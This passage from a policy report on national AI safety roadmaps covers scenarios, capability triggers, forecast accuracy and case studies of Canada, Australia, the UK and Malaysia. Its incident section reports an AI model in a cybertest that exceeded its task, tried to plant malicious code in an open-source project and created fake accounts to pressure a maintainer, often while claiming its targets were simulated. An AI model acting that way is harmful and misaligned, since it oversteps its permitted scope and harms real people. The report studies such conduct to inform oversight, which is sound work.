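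The exercise is most useful for sorting actions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call an action "no regrets" if it would help in most or all of the scenarios. Examples include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, securing computer systems and keeping copies of essential knowledge offline. A "necessary bet", such as an emergency plan for shutting down a rogue system, matters mainly in one scenario.

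Governments would normally carry out the first kind and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think they may need to implement both as soon as possible. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of human-level or superintelligent AI within five years would be too serious to ignore, and that acting now is relatively cheap. This is convincing for emergency plans, but some of the bets are expensive, and some conflict, so a government can prepare for them but cannot fully carry them all out at once. For example, they suggest removing regulatory barriers to speed up AI adoption for AI Stall, but international limits on adoption, if necessary, for Precarious Precipice.

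Other governments use scenarios to test policies they are already considering. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four, which the federal foresight unit describes as tools for questioning assumptions, not predictions. The UK Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023 and has since updated it. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". They range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with large economic effects, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

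For example, drafters could apply such a test to a roadmap that plans to open a laboratory for testing medical AI in 2028. If progress is slow, the laboratory will open in time to test most of the models that hospitals want to buy. If progress is fast, hospitals may use several generations of untested models before it opens. The drafters could keep the laboratory and add a cheap interim measure, such as relying on a foreign institute's test results starting next year.

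### Learning from tests and incidents

Real events can show drafters which of their assumptions are wrong. The British institute's July 2026 test, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, is a good example because investigators have examined it closely.

In a test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

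The result, nine out of 43 (21 percent), shows that the behaviour is possible, which is enough to justify planning for it. It is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

Staff at the institute later repeated the test in simulated copies. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to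 take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Otherwise, officials could dismiss almost any alarming result by saying that the model thought it was in a simulation.

Experts had partly foreseen this kind of incident. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had warned that AI agents can cause harm before people have time to intervene, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Participants in the Ottawa workshop had called for incident reporting modelled on aviation safety. But most governments had not acted on such warnings, and few of those the World Internet Conference compared had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

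Near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. A roadmap can require public testers and large AI users to report them within a few days, and name an office that must check whether each report calls for a change in the plan. The number of reports is a poor measure of risk, since it will rise when reporting improves. A single well-documented case can be enough to justify a change if it shows that a safeguard does not work.

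### How accurate recent forecasts were

Experts have not predicted AI progress well enough for drafters to schedule each action for the right year. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that most people had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
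|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | It did so by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
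| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
| Most forecasters | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | None so far |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd was assessing some of his own predictions, but he was hardly lenient and gives several examples of predictions that were far too cautious.

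Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. In 2025 several forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Some one-year forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, when the actual score was 40.7 percent. However, the same group's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. That error is more worrying for a safety roadmap because attackers can use the ability that was underestimated.

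A government that relied on the researchers' median forecast in early 2025 would have left planning for AI capable of original mathematics to a later generation of officials, and its roadmap would have been out of date in its second year. Scenarios can become outdated just as quickly. Precarious Precipice assumes that by 2030 AI agents can finish coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days. In April 2026, agents were already completing tasks that take an expert three hours fairly reliably.

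Todd attributes some of the errors to misreading benchmark scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. An official who sees a model's score on a hacking test rise from 2 to 4 percent may conclude that little has changed, although two more doublings would bring it to 16 percent.

Some fixed dates are still useful despite these errors. The forecasts about jobs and GDP held up, and passing a law or training a specialist takes about the same time however AI develops. A roadmap can set firm deadlines for work that depends mainly on the government, but fixed dates are a bad fit for actions that should follow a change in what AI can do.

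### Tying actions to triggers

A trigger is an observable event that obliges the government to reconsider or begin an action. Without triggers, a government can call its roadmap "living", as Malaysia does, and still have nobody responsible for changing it.

Sarma and colleagues match each type of measure to the evidence that should prompt it. These distinctions are useful, even though the advice is a reasoned argument that has not been tested and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction.

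| Measure | When to start |
|---|---|
| Expert staff, capacity to test models, monitoring, international forums | At once |
| Research funding and training | At once, and without interruption |
| Stricter security measures against a dangerous ability | When a test demonstrates the ability, even if nobody has released the model |
| Retraining and income support for displaced workers | Build the system now; activate it when job losses or falling wages appear |

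The third row refers to tests because waiting for widespread use could be disastrous. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. But a government can only react to a demonstrated ability if it has people who can test for it, so testing capacity belongs in the first row.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing a whole strategy if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. They warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks expected to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on the circumstances.

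A good compromise is for the trigger to require a decision but leave the choice to a named minister. The roadmap would set a deadline for the minister to either start the prepared action or publish reasons for not doing so.

### A trigger for hospital security

Suppose a government fears that criminals will use AI to break into hospital software. The attack would take a skilled person 64 hours. The best models can currently complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and this length doubles every four months. Hospitals would need eight months to repair their weakest systems, including a month for the government to decide and release the money.

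The table shows how much warning the government would get from three possible triggers, at the current pace and at a faster one.

| Trigger: models can complete tasks of | Warning if the length doubles every four months | Warning if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 12 months | 9 months |
| 16 hours | 8 months | 6 months |
| 32 hours | 4 months | 3 months |

The 16-hour trigger gives just enough warning at the current pace, but if progress speeds up, the repairs will finish two months late. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so the government should choose an eight-hour trigger instead.

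The roadmap entry could then be short. The country's safety institute tests the leading models every month on a copy of a hospital network. If a model completes eight-hour tasks in at least half of its attempts, the institute informs the health minister within three days. The minister has until the end of the month to release the repair money or explain publicly why not.

Some of the work has to begin before the trigger. The institute needs the copy of the network and people to run the tests, parliament needs to set aside the money, and each hospital needs a list of its software. If replacing the oldest equipment takes 15 months, even the eight-hour trigger would come too late, so the hospitals should start replacing it now. A false alarm would do little harm in this case, because the repairs would protect patients' records from ordinary hackers even if AI progress stopped at eight hours.

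### Can a trigger come too late?

The calculation assumes that the government learns of a new ability soon after it appears, which may not happen. Australia's government, for example, did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September. Tests can also miss an ability, particularly when models recognise that they are being tested. And progress may be sudden, with a model going straight from four-hour tasks to 64-hour ones.

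A trigger based on demonstrated capability makes little sense for the most extreme risks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that once a superintelligence exists that nobody can control, it will most likely be too late to stop it. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI matches human abilities within the next few years, much of the preparation they recommend may not be finished in time.

Abandoning triggers and introducing every safeguard immediately also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and make it harder to use AI for defence. A rule written for the wrong danger can also use up the staff and political support needed to address the real one.

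It makes more sense to use triggers only for measures that can safely wait. A government should start immediately on any measure that would take longer to put in place than the warning it can expect, and on preventing harms that it could not undo. International agreements on superintelligence meet both criteria, since they could take years to negotiate and the harms they aim to prevent could be irreversible. Restrictions that are burdensome but quick to introduce and easy to lift can wait for a trigger, as long as officials have drafted them beforehand.

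Drafters can also make late warnings less likely by using several indicators. In the hospital example, a near miss at a foreign testing institute or an attempted AI attack on any hospital could require the minister to decide, even if the monthly tests showed nothing unusual. If all the indicators failed, patients would depend on the country's ability to withstand an incident, for example by having spare beds and staff who can work from paper records.

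## What became of the recommendations

Governments often accept advice and then fail to carry it out. If a health minister announces hospital repairs but the money never arrives, for example, nobody is protected. Many recommendations are also so vague that an outsider cannot tell whether they have been carried out.

### Making a recommendation traceable

An outsider can trace what became of a recommendation only if it specifies an action, an owner, a budget, a deadline and an indicator for measuring the result. The World Bank handbook's template for an implementation plan has no separate entry for a budget. Drafters should add one, because an unfunded action is easy to postpone.

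The handbook's results framework separates outputs (what a programme produces) from outcomes (its immediate effects) and impacts (its long-term effects). Its main example is again the objective of responsible AI innovation and adoption in companies. The outcome indicator is the share of registered firms that offer AI-based services, which the coordinating body measures with an annual survey. One action is to give small firms grants, loans and tax incentives. Its indicators include the number of small firms trying out AI, with a 2024 baseline, yearly targets and a final target for 2028.

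Anyone could check this programme's progress, but only on adoption. The other indicators measure how many people use the firms' AI pilots, how much the firms invest in AI and how many people they employ. A firm that sold a biased hiring tool to hundreds of employers would improve the programme's results. A safety roadmap needs indicators that get worse when AI does harm.

If a task force recommends that the government "promote independent audits of high-risk AI", a ministry could claim to have done so by hosting a conference. The table shows a version of the recommendation that would be harder to claim falsely.

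| Element | Entry in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Action | Independent auditors test every diagnostic AI system in public hospitals once every two years |
| Owner | The health regulator |
| Budget | $6 million a year from 2027 to 2030 |
| Deadline | First audits by June 2028, all systems by December 2030 |
| Output indicator | Share of systems audited in the past two years: 5% in 2026, 50% in 2028, 100% in 2030 |
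| Outcome indicator | Gap in missed diagnoses between the best- and worst-served groups of patients: 6 percentage points in 2026, at most 3 in 2030 |
| Data source | Hospital records, with spot checks by the national audit office |

The two indicators measure different things. If the auditors test every system but the gap stays at 6 points, the policy has failed even though the regulator has done its job. The handbook suggests a full evaluation halfway through a strategy, which here would be the end of 2028, early enough to change what the auditors look for.

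### Canada: more money for safety, but no general AI law

Canada launched its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, eight months after its public consultation opened. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) had listed safety-focused research, risk-based regulation and liability laws among the consultation's main themes. The strategy met some of these requests much more fully than others.

| Request in the consultation | What the government did |
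|---|---|
| Safety research | C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Certification standards that depend on risk | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme |
| Clear disclosure of AI use | Work on watermarks for AI-generated content |
| Protection of privacy | A promise of modern privacy law, followed by a bill |
| Independent audits | Evaluations of AI models by the safety institute |
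| Strict regulation with penalties | Plans for privacy and online safety laws |
| Strict liability for harm | No matching measure |

The money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is the clearest success. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the money will pay for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) also promises such evaluations. The institute was easy to expand because it already existed. It is part of ISED, draws on the National Research Council's staff and funds outside researchers through the research organisation CIFAR. In July 2026 it published advice on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

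The safety institute gets less than 2 percent of the C$2.73 billion that New Space Economy, a trade publication, lists across ten items in the strategy. A programme for creative technology gets the same amount. The list also includes C$700 million for computing power and C$500 million to help small and medium-sized businesses finance AI tools.

Audits only partly meet the recommendation. Many respondents expected harm from the way organizations such as banks and welfare offices use a language model, and an institute that evaluates the model does not find out how they use it. The value of certification will depend on who has to get it. If the scheme is voluntary, a company with an unsafe product can choose not to apply.

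The main omissions are legal measures. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists privacy and online safety laws, national safety capabilities and secure government systems under the strategy's protection pillar. It does not list a general AI law or strict liability, and neither is among the safety measures that New Space Economy describes. The government had proposed a broader law in 2022. Bill C-27 included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act with duties and fines for high-impact systems, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its successor, Bill C-36, is the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* records its first reading after the strategy's launch, a stage at which a bill is not yet binding.

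The consultation's themes and the make-up of the task force suggested to Scassa that the strategy would be about "everything except governance and regulation". ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is better than that, since it puts protecting Canadians first among its six pillars. But its growth targets are much easier to track than its safety ones. The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and Statistics Canada already measures that share. To make its "transparent evaluations" as easy to track, the institute would have to commit to evaluating a set number of models, publishing each report by a set date and reporting whether developers had fixed the problems it found.

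### Australia: guardrails proposed, shelved and partly revived

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and users of these systems would have had to manage risks, test and monitor their models, keep records, let people challenge decisions, and show through a conformity assessment that they complied. The department described three ways to put the guardrails into law: amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or passing a new AI act.

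On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard, also with ten guardrails. Nine were the same as in the mandatory proposal. For the tenth, the government asked organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, whereas the mandatory version required them to prove compliance through a conformity assessment.

In October 2025, new guidance condensed the voluntary version into six practices. By then the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government finished reviewing gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws and regulators, supported by the new AI Safety Institute.

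Existing Australian rules on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and online safety apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. In 2024, Parliament made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. It also amended the Privacy Act so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs for decisions that could significantly affect people. However, none of these rules requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it.

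The Medicare breach was followed in November 2026 by the announcement of a plan for an AI safety regulator. An assessment in January 2026 would have recorded the guardrails as a failure. The breach put compulsory outside scrutiny back on the agenda, which a detailed proposal and a public consultation had not done in two years, although the announcement creates no duties until parliament passes a law. Drafters whose advice is rejected should therefore keep the text up to date in case an incident revives interest in it.

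### The United Kingdom: a roadmap that lost its ministry

Commitment 29 of the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 led to a plan for AI assurance, in which independent firms test, audit and certify AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that plan in September 2025.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market. DSIT expects the market to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats the £18.8 billion forecast, but also quotes a director of the industry association techUK who sees potential for sixfold growth over a decade, or about £6 billion. Because the forecasts are so far apart, £18.8 billion is a poor target, and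 the market's size would not show whether the roadmap had worked.

Its four actions are easier to follow.

| Action | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring together a consortium to professionalise the market | Launched in June 2026 for an initial period of one year |
| Write a skills and competencies framework | In progress |
| Map the information that assurance firms need from developers | In progress |
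| Set up an £11 million innovation fund | A measurement centre has started work; the fund was still to open for applications |

The consortium took nine months to launch. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and its members include the national accreditation and standards bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The consortium is writing a voluntary code of ethics. An auditor who breaks such a code may lose a professional title but can usually keep selling audits, unless clients or regulators require the title.

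The funding is harder to trace. In September 2025 the government expected to open its AI assurance fund for applications in spring 2026, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). A year later, techUK's *One year on* (2026) was still inviting members to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". On 21 January 2026, DSIT signed a contract with the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million before tax and says DSIT awarded it without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative supplier.

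NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the innovation fund. If the contract is paid from the fund's £11 million, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. If the money is separate, the government is spending almost twice what it promised. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes support for research, pilots and prototypes across eight industrial sectors, which £500,000 could not pay for. A budget line for each action would have shown whether the contract was part of the fund.

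The centre's contract is otherwise a good example of traceability, with an owner, a price, an end date and performance indicators, including at least three research outputs a year. But these indicators measure activity. NPL could meet the research target with 12 papers in four years even if no auditor used any of them. A better indicator would be the number of assurance firms that use the centre's tests, or how closely two firms agree when they test the same system.

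Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) the same month. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital policy went to the culture department. The Institute for Government notes that DSIT had existed for just over three years.

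The fact sheet on these changes does not mention the assurance roadmap, which belongs partly to AI strategy and partly to business growth. Even specialists had trouble working out who was in charge. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, told Computer Weekly that moving AI to the business department could disrupt work on regulation, but AI strategy had gone to the Cabinet Office. In September, techUK still described DSIT as the consortium's supporter. The roadmap's web page now carries a notice that the Starmer government published it.

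The work continued all the same. The measurement centre scheduled its official launch for 10 November, and the event was fully booked, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. One likely reason the work continued is that the contract binds the government until 2030, whichever department manages it. Another is that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who had announced both the centre and the consortium, kept the job and joined the cabinet. The consortium is less protected because its first term ends in mid-2027 and a new minister could let it lapse.

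Under Burnham, large sums have gone to security. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million, almost 11 times the size of the assurance fund, for the AI Security Institute. It also announced £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Legislation has moved more slowly. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan declined, at his party's autumn conference, to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to commit a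 crime. Copyright law also does not address dangerous models trained on licensed text. A few days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary", a phrase that does not commit him to a general AI bill.

### Malaysia: one coordinating body succeeds another

Malaysia's roadmap covered 2021 to 2025, but the science ministry did not launch it until August 2022, when more than a quarter of that period had passed. Under the roadmap, an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit was to oversee committees on policy and law, ethics, talent, research and data sharing, and to have its own foresight and risk management function.

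The clearest result for AI ethics came in September 2024, when Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics. Three months later, the government launched the National AI Office, with RM10 million in the 2025 budget. The office answers to the digital ministry, which was created in December 2023, so Malaysia moved responsibility for AI before its roadmap had ended.

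The new office was to produce the plan for 2026–2030, a regulatory framework, a study of how AI affects the government, and a report on how ready each sector is to adopt AI. The plan and the framework should continue from where the first roadmap ended, but neither the study nor the sector report is designed to show which of the roadmap's actions the government finished, which it abandoned, and why.

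A review of what became of the last roadmap's recommendations would be the most useful study for anyone drafting the next plan. If the ethics committee rarely met because its members had other jobs, for example, the new plan should fund full-time staff. If the committee met every month but companies ignored its guidelines, the new plan should provide for a regulator. Without a review, the government could repeat either mistake. The review would not have to be expensive. Two officials could list the roadmap's actions, ask the owner of each for evidence of the result and publish the answers within a few months.

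The creation of Malaysia's National AI Office is weak evidence of success. A government may replace a coordinating unit because it worked and deserves a larger role, or because it failed. Malaysia's roadmap named a coordinator from the start, which many countries fail to do, but a coordinator can only press other ministries for results if each action has its own owner and deadline.

### Which recommendations survive

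In all four countries, governments were readier to spend money and create organisations than to regulate AI in general.

| Kind of recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| More money for an existing body | The Canadian and British institutes |
| A new body | Australia's institute, Britain's measurement centre, Malaysia's National AI Office |
| A voluntary scheme | Australia's safety standard, Britain's planned code of ethics for auditors, Malaysia's ethics guidelines |
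| A binding rule against one harm | Bans on AI-made sexual images in Australia and Britain; a similar bill in Canada |
| A binding rule for AI in general | Canada's lapsed AI act, Australia's shelved guardrails |

This is partly because a minister can often set up an office or publish guidelines without a new law, while a bill must pass parliament before an election or a new session makes it lapse. Canada's AI bill spent two and a half years in parliament without passing.

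Who bears the cost probably matters more. Taxpayers share the cost of a safety institute, and few will notice C$50 million. A testing requirement imposes costs on a few companies, which have good reason to oppose it and can threaten to launch their products elsewhere. The many people it would protect mostly don't know they need protection. Ministers who have promised growth from AI are also reluctant to do anything investors might dislike.

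This would explain why narrow bans do better. The victims of sexual deepfakes are identifiable, and hardly any company will publicly defend the product. It may also explain Australia's change of direction, because in the Medicare breach a general risk had a specific victim. But South Korea and the European Union have passed broad AI laws, so the pattern in these four countries is not inevitable. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of cost and procedure.

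The recommendations that survive most easily don't necessarily do the most good. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than before but still depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Laws, in turn, need institutions to enforce them. In an example Narayan gave from the Industrial Revolution, Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate to enforce them, and even then there were only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Drafters who want a binding rule could therefore start by recommending testers and inspectors, who are easier to get approved and will be needed for the rule anyway.

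Drafters can also commit to actions in forms that are hard to reverse, such as contracts or laws. A four-year contract outlasted DSIT, and a law stays in force until parliament repeals it, but a policy paper can suddenly be left with no one responsible for it. If an action has to continue after the government that approved it leaves office, the roadmap should name a successor to whoever is responsible, or assign the action to a body that ministers cannot abolish on their own.

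### What audits have found

Only an audit can show whether governments carried out the recommendations they adopted, and the most detailed one covers the United States. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that the government had met each of the 45 requirements in two presidential orders and one act of Congress on AI. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required inventory of their AI systems, even though some of these agencies demonstrably used machine learning.

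Agencies may have met some requirements without telling the public, so the true rate of compliance could be higher. Even so, these were legal obligations of a rich government with many AI specialists. A roadmap, which carries no penalty for noncompliance, will probably do worse unless someone checks on it regularly. The method is easy to copy, since it requires only a list of promises and a search for evidence that each was kept.

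A 2024 European Court of Auditors report on the European Union's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 found that the European Commission had had limited success in coordinating with national governments. The investment targets had not changed since 2018 and were so vague that governments had little to aim for and the auditors could not measure how far short the governments had fallen. The Commission also lacked a proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed.

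### Measuring the effect of a strategy

An audit can show that a government kept its promises, but not that the promises made a difference. Hospitals, for example, might have started testing their AI systems even without a national strategy, because of a scandal or because insurers demanded it.

Economists often deal with this problem by comparing changes in two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 20 countries adopt AI safety roadmaps in 2027 and 20 similar countries do not. By 2030 the share of hospitals that test their AI systems has risen from 10 to 40 percent in the first group and from 12 to 32 percent in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

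(40 − 10) − (32 − 12) = 10 percentage points

Someone who looked only at the countries with roadmaps would have credited the roadmaps with all 30 points, three times as much.

The estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the roadmaps. That is often doubtful, because governments that already care about AI safety are more likely to write a roadmap. Researchers can check whether the two groups were improving at the same pace before 2027. If testing was already spreading faster in the countries that later adopted roadmaps, the true effect is probably smaller than 10 points. It is also increasingly hard to find similar countries without a national strategy, because so many now have one.

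The choice of outcome measure can also spoil such a study. Some AI governance indexes award points for having a strategy, so a study using one would find that strategies improve a country's score. Hospital tests, reported incidents and compensation paid to victims are better measures, although few countries collect comparable data on them. A government that wants to know whether its roadmap works could introduce an action in some regions a year before others and compare the results. If it chose the first regions by lottery, it would not have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

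### Why adoption does not prove influence

A recommendation can be adopted, funded and effective without having influenced the government, which may have asked for advice it already intended to follow.

Canada's strategy closely resembles the themes of the consultation that led to it, in which ISED asked the public how to achieve four goals.

| What ISED asked about in October 2025 | Pillar of the June 2026 strategy |
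|---|---|
| Speeding up safe adoption of AI | Powering shared prosperity |
| Scaling up Canadian AI champions | Scaling Canadian AI champions |
| Strengthening sovereign infrastructure | Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation |
| Building public trust, supporting skills and ensuring safety | Protecting Canadians; empowering Canadians |

Only the sixth pillar, on international partnerships, has no direct counterpart in the questions. The government may have listened carefully and found that the public agreed with its priorities, but it would have had much the same pillars if it had ignored every answer. Contradictions in the responses make it harder to tell whether they had any influence, because the government could have cited ISED's summary of them to support almost any strategy. As Attard-Frost observed, the summary supports strong regulation in some places and "streamlining regulatory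 frameworks" in others.

AI education shows why it is hard to tell whether the recommendations influenced policy. Das and colleagues cite a review of 84 earlier Canadian AI governance initiatives, few of which covered AI education and training. ISED asked about education in its consultation, respondents called for national AI literacy, and the government now promises free AI training for everyone in its new strategy. That promise may reflect ISED's existing interest in education rather than the responses.

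Counting adopted recommendations can greatly exaggerate a task force's influence. Suppose a government adopts 60 of a task force's 100 recommendations, a success rate of 60 percent. Budgets and speeches from before the task force met show that the government had already planned 50 of the 100, and it adopted 45 of those. Only the other 50 could have changed the government's mind. It adopted 15 of them, or 30 percent, and might have thought of some of those 15 by itself.

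The strongest evidence that a recommendation influenced policy is a change of position soon after the government received it. If a minister opposes strict liability in March, receives a task force's argument for it in May and proposes it in June, the argument probably contributed to the change. Comparing drafts also helps, because a measure that appears only after a consultation is more likely to have come from it. A government could make its influences easy to check by publishing its plans before it asks for advice, then stating which submissions led it to change them. If it does not, freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps.

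Rejected advice can also influence policy later. When Australian officials draft the law for their new regulator, they can draw on ten guardrails, three legal options and the public's comments from 2024. If the bill contains duties to test models and keep records, the earlier proposal will probably have shaped it, even though the government left the guardrails out of its national plan.
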